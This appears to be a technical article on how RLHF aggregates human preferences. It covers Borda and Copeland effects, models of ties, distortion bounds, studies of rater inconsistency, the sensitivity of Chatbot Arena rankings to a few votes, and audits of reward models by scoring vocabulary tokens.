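Ranking candidates by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the matching of predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), applied the result to RLHF. It describes the problem as one of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity and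 the instruction the rater was following, which differs between comparisons when a team mixes those for helpfulness with those for harmlessness. A pooled fit averages over any hidden context by the Borda count.

The proof assumes that there is enough data for observed shares to equal the true ones, that raters compare all pairs equally often, and that each answer can take any score. Under those assumptions, the Borda count favours answers that few people object to. No rater puts B last, while four put A last. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that the Borda count can systematically favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

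### Why voting first can reverse the order

After a majority vote, each pair has one label, so an answer's wins are the pairs in which the majority preferred it. By the same argument, the model then ranks answers by their number of wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce their data to majority labels and treat the lost detail as noise.

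In the voted data A never loses and C never wins, so the loss keeps falling as their scores move apart, and no finite set of scores minimizes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty, (λ/2) × Σ r², to the loss. The penalty keeps the scores finite and makes the solution unique, and the order still follows the number of wins.

Pooling and voting agree whenever a single Bradley-Terry model describes the whole pool of raters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the higher-scoring answer in any pair then also has the majority, so the top-scoring answer beats every other. The paper also shows that when no single model fits, RLHF can fail to choose an answer that beats every other by majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which five people rank three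 colours. Three of them rank blue first, but pooling their pairwise comparisons gives red 7 wins and blue 6.

Majority voting can produce a cycle. If one rater ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same score.

Teams that pay for only one label per pair still face the choice between pooling and voting. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF follows pairwise majorities in that setting, but each majority is a single rater's label. Suppose a team draws one of the ten raters at random for each pair. B then comes out on top with probability 40% and A with probability 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle, so no response comes out on top.

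### Weighting and dropping raters

To count some raters for less, an analyst multiplies each judgment's loss by a weight:

loss = −Σₖ wₖ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If each of the six raters counts 1 and each of the four counts w, A still has 12 wins, while B has 4w against A and 6 + 4w against C, or 6 + 8w in total. B therefore leads only when w exceeds 0.75. This means the smaller group decides the pooled result once it supplies more than a third of the judgments, whereas under majority voting it needs more than half. The two rules disagree when its share is between a third and a half.

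Unequal workloads, like those in Anthropic's early project, also act as weights. If the four raters each complete 70% as many comparisons as the others, w is 0.7 and A leads.

Dropping a rater means setting that rater's weight to zero. If the analyst drops two of the four, A has 12 wins and B has 10, so A leads in the pooled fit as well. A screen for agreement with the majority would pick out only the four, because each of them agrees with it on just one of the three pairs, while each of the six agrees on all three.

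Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it by misreporting their preferences. This is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF shares it. In the example, three of the six raters who favour A could falsely claim to prefer C to B. A would then lead with 12 wins to B's 11.

### Dropping ties, and all eight specifications

Now suppose the six raters prefer A to B only slightly. They choose A if the form requires a choice, but mark a tie if it offers one. An analyst who drops ties then has only four judgments on that pair, all for B, so B leads whether the analyst pools the judgments or counts votes.

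Two ways of combining judgments, two sets of raters and two treatments of ties make eight specifications.

| Combining judgments | Raters | Slight preferences | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | All ten | Forced choice | B |
| Pool | All ten | Ties, dropped | B |
| Pool | Two of the four dropped | Forced choice | A |
| Pool | Two of the four dropped | Ties, dropped | B |
| Vote | All ten | Forced choice | A |
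| Vote | All ten | Ties, dropped | B |
| Vote | Two of the four dropped | Forced choice | A |
| Vote | Two of the four dropped | Ties, dropped | B |

B leads in five and A in three. Only the two pooled fits with forced choices have finite scores without the penalty.

The treatment of ties has the largest effect. B leads in all four specifications that drop ties but in only one of the four that force a choice. As in any multiverse analysis, the score of five to three depends on which options the analyst includes. Halpern and colleagues mention a third treatment, which counts each tie as half a win for each answer. B leads in all four specifications that use it, so adding them would change the score to nine to three.

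The scores also depend on whether the analyst drops ties before or after counting votes. The table assumes that the analyst drops them before. If ties count as votes, and the most common label among all ten raters wins, the label for A and B is "tie", by six votes to four. The analyst then drops that pair, which leaves A and B with one win each over C, so they get equal scores.

### Two formulas for ties

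Instead of dropping ties, an analyst can use a model that predicts them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on tied pairs and compares two extensions of Bradley-Terry. Both extensions use strengths λ = e^r, where r is the score, and a parameter ν that sets how common ties are.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, has

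P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + νλⱼ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λᵢλⱼ / [(λᵢ + νλⱼ)(λⱼ + νλᵢ)]

The Davidson model, from 1970, has

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

Rao and Kupper reasoned that people cannot perceive very small differences, so a rater declares a tie when the perceived gap is below a threshold, log ν. Davidson required the odds of i beating j, excluding ties, to always be λᵢ to λⱼ. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both.

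For two answers whose scores differ by 1, the last two columns of the table give the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn if the analyst dropped the ties, or if the form forced a choice and raters who saw no difference picked at random.

| True model | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | none | 26.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
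| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties does not distort the estimated gap if people behave as Davidson assumed, but it exaggerates the gap by almost half if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. Analysts who drop ties therefore rely, knowingly or not, on an assumption about how people come to declare them.

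The last column illustrates a theorem by Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that raters follow the Rao-Kupper model, that the form doesn't allow ties, and that raters who would have declared a tie choose at random. If Δ is the true gap, the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns is

Δ + log{ [2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)] / [1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ)] }

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small, even with unlimited data. When annotators choose at random between answers that seem equal, every percentage moves towards 50%, which produces a weaker preference in the fitted model. With ν = 3, very small gaps shrink by a quarter and a gap of 3 shrinks by about 15%. No gap shrinks by more than log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 for ν = 3.

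Shrinking the gaps leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it changes the policy, because the policy is trained on the reward minus a penalty for drift. In the Davidson case, forced choices exactly halve every gap, which has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling that penalty.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of random choice, and Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties to test it against. The six raters in the example would have violated it, because when forced to choose they all pick A, which they like slightly better. Had they tossed a coin instead, about three of the six would have picked A, and B would have won by about seven to three. Whether to force a choice therefore depends on whether slight preferences contain information, which varies between tasks. An analyst could check this by asking the same raters twice.

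Ties can also mislead because, under Davidson's model, dropping them is harmless only if the same model applies to everyone. In the example, the raters who declare ties all lean the same way, so dropping their ties removes one side of a disagreement. Fitting Davidson's formula to the full record wouldn't restore A either, since it counts each tie as half a win for each answer.

### How the choice of comparisons matters

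C ranks last in both the pooled and the voted ranking, but how often it appears determines whether the pooled fit puts A or B first. Without C, the pooled fit would agree with the direct comparison and put A first. If the team draws both answers of each pair at random, with A and B equally common, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which a tiny change in how often one answer is sampled changes which answer ranks first. Half the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer rises from 2% to 4% of the sampled answers, the first answer replaces the second at the top. Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with infinite data that cover every pair.

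Near-copies have the same effect, and language models produce many of them. In the pooled fit with two raters dropped, A leads B by 12 wins to 10. If the model that wrote the candidates also produced two paraphrases of C, and raters ranked them right next to C, A's total would rise to 24 and B's to 26. B would then lead, although no rater had changed their mind. An analyst who removed near-duplicates first would still get A.

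Weights can correct for this. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss in which every answer has a weight w(y), and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers with close neighbours count for less. If the three versions of C share the weight that C had alone, A ranks first again. With a small penalty on the scores, and provided that similar answers get similar judgments, adding a near-copy then barely changes any score. The analyst still has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

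### Which answer is better for the raters

The example shows only that defensible rules can give different results. Judging which result is better requires a standard, and much of the recent theory uses average utility, which is how much an answer is worth to a rater, averaged over all raters.

The ten rankings don't determine which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose the six value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the four value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the six value B at 0.1, and the four value B at 0.2 and C at 0.1. A's average is still 0.60, but B's is 0.14. All ten rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

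Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on pooled comparisons would learn to leave it out, which would spare the majority a small annoyance but greatly harm the minority. They also warn against the opposite policy, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

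In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility that was possible. Their model assumes that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger η means more consistent choices. Utilities can differ from person to person, so the model does not limit how much raters disagree.

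If each rater supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 for η = 1 and 2.53 for η = 5. At η = 5, a person who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

The proof relies on populations like this one, with η = 5. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. In comparisons with the special answer, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it 62% of the time, and every pair of answers splits 50-50 overall. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but it can't be identified from the comparisons. Choice probabilities can't exceed 100%, so strong preferences affect the comparisons less than in proportion to their strength.

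Without the penalty for drift, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then strictly greater than the limit D(η), at least about η when η is large, and never more than D(η)², which is 6.4 for η = 5. With a constraint on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with η.

In the example, nearly all comparisons involve one answer that the starting model almost never writes. The trained policy must choose between two other answers, whose scores depend mostly on how each did against the rare one. The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the policy can produce. It is an open question whether the problem remains when the two match.

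Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit D(η) exactly. It looks for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any rival policy's in head-to-head comparisons, and it does this without training a reward model. In the ten-rater example with forced choices, it picks A, which a majority prefers to each of the other two answers. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy chooses at random among several answers.

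This is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't prove that A is the right answer, because the guarantee concerns the worst case and B could have the higher average. Averaging utilities is also a debatable standard, since it assumes that one person's 0.5 is comparable to another's. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone who cares about equality would choose an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, although the averages are the same.

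All of these limits come from treating raters as anonymous and collecting very few comparisons from each. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater in a population, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured. This can't be done with a dataset that lacks rater identifiers, such as Anthropic's.

Knowing which groups a user belongs to also helps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that can answer differently depending on the user's groups, which may overlap. Given one comparison each from enough people, the policy achieves the D(η) limit for every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but is much larger if any group is very small. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer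 that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee assumes that each individual's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the groups are fixed in advance, and that each user's groups are known both in training and in use.

### What theory cannot show

A proof that reversals can happen doesn't establish how often they do, and some conditions rule them out. If each prompt has only two answers and raters judge each pair equally often, pooling and voting rank the same answer first and differ only in the size of the gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order also matches the order of average utilities if disagreement between raters resembles random noise that affects every answer alike. Reversals require people who differ systematically and at least three answers, or three kinds of answer that recur across prompts.

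Real reward models also break the assumption that each answer can take any score. A network computes its scores from features of the text, so raising one answer's score changes others' scores. An extreme case is a reward model that uses only length, trained on raters who all prefer a 100-word answer to a 110-word one and a 200-word answer to both. The best fit rewards length, because two of the three comparisons favor the longer answer and involve larger differences in length. It therefore scores the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every rater preferred the 100-word answer.

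The Borda count can never do this. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such failures can occur for a wide family of losses when scores are a linear function of fixed features, and later work extended it to richer models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that linear reward models can also violate pairwise majorities, even when raters compare every pair equally often. The base model largely determines which features are available, so its effect on the ranking can't be neatly separated from the aggregation rule's.

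A few results use real opinions, though none counts reversals in preference data. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey asking 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each reply, then ranked the replies. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. They chose this question as an illustration and had to infer utilities from survey answers, so the case shows little more than that real opinions can have the required pattern. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

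Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the results on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group therefore got about 78% of what the best single policy for it would have delivered, which is a moderate loss. Coffee may well divide people less than politics or religion does.

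How often reversals occur in a real preference dataset depends on how large the minorities are, whether they disagree consistently, how many answers each prompt has and which pairs the raters saw. Finding the frequency requires counting reversals in data that record several raters' separate judgments of the same answers.

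## Re-analyses of existing human ratings

Researchers can process the same ratings in different ways and compare the results to see whether a decision changes labels or rankings, without training a reward model. The re-analyses below test several decisions from the pipeline, including which raters to keep, how to treat ties and which individual judgments to drop. They don't count how often pooling and voting disagree.

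### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings of AI answers are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so the wording of the question affects the answer. If ratings of AI answers can also be almost random or depend on wording, analysts have a reason to look for those ratings before they pool or count any.

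The team searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who contradicted themselves. PRISM scores run from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The team used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. It called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 or more points, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets.

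By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In one striking case, a PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

### How many of the contradictions are real

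In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs from PRISM, the answers were different. Someone who scores two different answers to the same prompt differently is expressing a preference, which is what PRISM was meant to record. In the other 65 pairs the answers were identical, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. These 44 are the clearest contradictions, with an average gap of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of them the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, as with the greeting, and that in 14 of them people could reasonably have seen the answer in more than one way.

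Because the team examined only pairs with large score gaps, these cases can't show how often people give the same answer the same score. Some may also not be contradictions, because PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening message side by side. The same greeting might deserve 100 next to three poor answers and 50 next to three better ones.

The robustness checks raise a similar doubt. They use a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, 43,933 at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of these are inconsistent, compared with 20% in the narrower pool. The rate stays between 54% and 55% at every threshold tested. People have more reason to score two prompts differently when the prompts are less alike, so a measure of self-contradiction should fall as similarity rises. Here it rises slightly, from 52% for pairs with a similarity between 0.60 and 0.90 to 55% for pairs above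 that. Many of the pairs in the wider pool probably compare different answers to one prompt.

The threshold for counting a gap as inconsistent matters much more. If the gap must be at least twice the standard deviation of the rater's own score differences, the inconsistency rate in the widest pools falls from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. They expected people to give different scores to the two prompts in each of the other four pairs. For example, a request for a graphic story about animal abuse should score higher than a request for a milder one. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations, the rater's scores differed in the expected direction.

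Raters do contradict themselves, but less often than the headline rates suggest. The three equivalent pairs give a fairer estimate. Their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 observations, and by more than 30 points in 17%. For the other four pairs, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 8% of observations.

Even these estimates depend on one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent. Raters gave the two reactor requests average scores of 80 and 65, so the wording affected the group as a whole. Removing individual raters would not correct this effect.

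### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters at the median by consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and across raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Keeping only the more consistent raters flips the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistent ratings skew permissive, so counting all raters equally makes the labels too lenient.

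This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which has nothing to do with pairs or 15-point gaps. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and the team kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, the team calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

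The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, and a rater with a low ratio counts as consistent.

People who rate nearly everything as very harmful may look consistent only because their scores have little room to vary. If a rater squeezes all scores into half the range, the variances in the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. But a ceiling can still distort the ratio if it compresses scores within the themes more than elsewhere.

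Suppose three raters agree perfectly about which of ten prompts are worse. Five prompts belong to a theme, and the other five are milder and belong to none. Compared with the middle rater, the strict rater scores everything 20 points higher, up to a maximum of 100, and the lenient rater scores everything 20 points lower, down to a minimum of 0.

| Rater | Scores within the theme | Other scores | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
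|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 67 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Lenient | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 33 | 0.26 |

Although nobody has contradicted themselves, the strict rater looks the most consistent and the lenient one the least, as in PluriHarms. This pattern depends on the themes containing mainly the more harmful prompts. If the five milder prompts formed their own theme, the strict and lenient raters would have the same average ratio. So the scale's limits could produce the correlation, but measuring how much of it they explain would take a simulation with the real prompts and themes.

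The ratio also penalises raters for distinguishing between prompts within a theme. Someone who scores a graphic request for animal abuse well above a mild one may be judging carefully, but their ratings have a higher variance within that theme than those of someone who gives both 100.

The 18.6% figure also needs a baseline. The team simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority label, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, the label flipped for 17 prompts when the team drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. The team does not state how many prompts the percentage is based on, and 17 out of 91 and 28 out of 150 would both give roughly 18.6%. Some labels would flip with any division of the raters, particularly for prompts close to the threshold. Comparing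 these flips with those from random halves would show how many are due to consistency.

Removing raters is an imprecise remedy. In the team's statistical model, raters' traits leave some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. Differences between raters account for only about a ninth of that unexplained variation, while differences between themes account for about half. None of the traits the team examined, including age, education and politics, predicted inconsistency well enough to screen people in advance. There was also no separate cluster of bad raters.

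An analyst who applied this filter to PluriHarms would therefore get stricter harm labels, but the ratio can't show whether those labels would be more accurate.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that careless raters cause the contradictions, so better screening would remove them. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. Another objection is that existing statistical models can account for the noise, for instance by giving each rater a separate reliability parameter. They reply that a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that symmetric noise would not lean towards permissiveness. The first point is convincing, but the second relies on the inconsistency ratio and shares its weaknesses.

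They also argue that large datasets average out random errors but not errors that all point the same way. They concede that full testing is expensive and propose a cheaper version, in which 5 to 8% of each person's items are repeats. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers turn to other training signals, but point out that it is still central to safety training and evaluation. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect trained models.

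The test takes little effort and seems worth running whatever one thinks of the harm result. Unless some raters judge the same item more than once, an analyst can't tell how much of the variation in ratings comes from people changing their minds and how much from disagreement between raters.

### Whose ratings count

Before analysts filter raters by their behavior, recruitment has already determined who is in the pool. This matters in PRISM, where counting only one region's participants can move a model seven places in the ranking.

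Chance probably explains some of that movement. PRISM has about 3,300 scores per model, so a region with 5% of the participants would supply only around 160 of them. A small change in the averages can also move a model several places when many models have similar scores. Still, the result comes from recounting the same scores with the same method. A company that recruits all its raters in one region would never see the other rankings.

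The contradictions in PRISM also bear on the 5-point tie threshold that Kirk and colleagues use. If the same person can score identical text 15 or more points apart, a 5-point difference may often mean nothing. (Scores that people give side by side are probably more reliable than scores from separate occasions, so the problem may be smaller than this comparison implies.)

### Ignoring ties in public votes

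Public voting sites provide far more judgments than most research datasets. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a draw. The site uses these votes to rank the models. Between 30 and 40% of votes are draws, so how analysts handle them could matter a great deal.

Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model's rating r changes after each vote to

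r + K(y − E)

where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, E is the expected result, and K sets the size of the change. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. If K is 20, a draw costs it about 5 points and gives them to the opponent.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested how updating ratings after draws affects predictions of later votes. They used three sets of about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes. Going through each set in chronological order, they predicted each vote as a win, loss or draw from the current ratings, then updated the ratings with the result. They did this with four rating systems, once updating after every vote and once skipping the updates after draws. In both cases, they still predicted the votes that ended in draws.

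Ignoring draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, and 0.7% and 0.5% for the other two systems. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain does not come from using less data. The absolute gain is small. On the 24,000 votes about models that search the web, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

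Tang and colleagues think draws reveal more about the prompt than about the models. They had a language model rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were 4 to 11% less likely for the most unequal tenth of pairings. This is weaker evidence against the usual tie formulas than it seems, because if equally good models tie half the time, Davidson's formula still gives a 47% chance of a tie at a score gap of 1.

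If easy and factual prompts produce more ties, an analyst who drops ties before training a reward model also shifts the data toward difficult or subjective prompts. The study measures how well ratings predict votes, so it doesn't show whether ignoring draws would change which model ranks first.

### Dropping a handful of votes

Which model ranks first can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model again. Because the refit is exact, any change of leader they report is real, but their search can miss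 smaller sets that would also change the leader.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test on most of the same datasets with a similar method.

| Dataset | Votes | Dropped to change the leader, Huang and colleagues | Dropped to change the leader, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 5 (0.01%) |
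| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena (images) | about 29,850 | 28 (0.09%) | 50 (0.17%) |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 179 (1.70%) |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | not tested |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | not tested |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

The two teams handle ties in equivalent ways, so ties can't explain why their counts differ. Each count is an upper limit on the number of votes needed, so the smaller one is the better estimate. The search seems to have missed a smaller set of votes in WebDev Arena, where it found 179. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried reversing votes instead of dropping them, which took about half to two thirds as many votes in the other datasets they tested but only 12 votes in WebDev Arena.

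The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were both upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview, ranked second, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those losses moves it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets affect the scores so much because a vote's influence grows with the difference between the result and the fitted model's prediction. If the fitted model gives the stronger side a 95% chance of winning, a loss influences that side's score 19 times as much as a win.

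Removing a small share of votes at random usually leaves the leader unchanged. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. But analysts rarely delete data at random, and a filter that removes votes a strong AI judge rates as implausible would target upsets like the two decisive votes. When the team had such a judge assess those two votes, it rated both as atypical.

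Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, but this helps only partly. Changing the top group in that ranking took 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena, which is more than in the ranking without these ties but still a small share of the data.

MT-bench is much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. But it compares only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also make it more stable, so the result does not prove that expert ratings are more robust.

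The rest of the ranking hardly moves. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the 30 Chatbot Arena votes that they estimated would disturb the overall order most, only about six of the 2,016 pairs of models changed places. When they instead removed the most influential model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining 63 models changed rank, one by 10 places. This resembles the earlier example in which an answer nobody ranked first determined whether A or B won. The seemingly routine choice of whether to keep comparisons with a retired model can change the ranking more than dropping a few votes does.

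### Changes in a rater's state

All of these re-analyses assume that a rater judges the same way throughout. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose testing that assumption. They hypothesize that people who work for long periods under stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present an audit plan but have no data on preference raters yet. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation.

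If people make a fraction f of their judgments in such a state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, that answer's share of all judgments rises by f × δ. For example, with f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50-50 split becomes 53-47. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

Shared working conditions can also make a dataset less informative than the same number of independent judgments. Suppose 1,000 raters each give one judgment and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 judgments carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

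To test the hypothesis, an analyst would ideally have rater identifiers, timestamps and a record of what each person had recently read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for preferences that drift within a session, especially after many sensitive prompts, and for shifts that appear in many raters at once. Preferences that stay stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions would count against the hypothesis. Few public datasets include these records. Without rater identifiers, an analyst could at most look for changes in the pooled data. The repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would also help, because they would show whether someone judges the same answers differently late in a shift.

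### From labels to trained models

Re-analyses of ratings show that labels and rankings can change, but not whether a trained model changes with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that, in an ideal case, a reward model that exactly reproduced the shift from 50% to 53% would raise the score gap between the two answers by 0.12. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, this would multiply the best possible policy's odds of giving the comforting answer over the other one by 3.3.

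Real reward models fit many thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so they may smooth out a small shift or extend it to prompts that nobody rated. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model. Answering that requires training on both versions of the data.

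## Audits of released reward models

Many developers publish their finished reward models, so researchers can measure the models' learned values without training anything. The researchers have a model score a set of answers and look for patterns in the scores.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran an exhaustive token search. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. They didn't have to guess in advance which values to test, although the question still limits which values can appear.

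One audit searched ten reward models from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard, nine from the top twenty plus the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Six were built on versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000.

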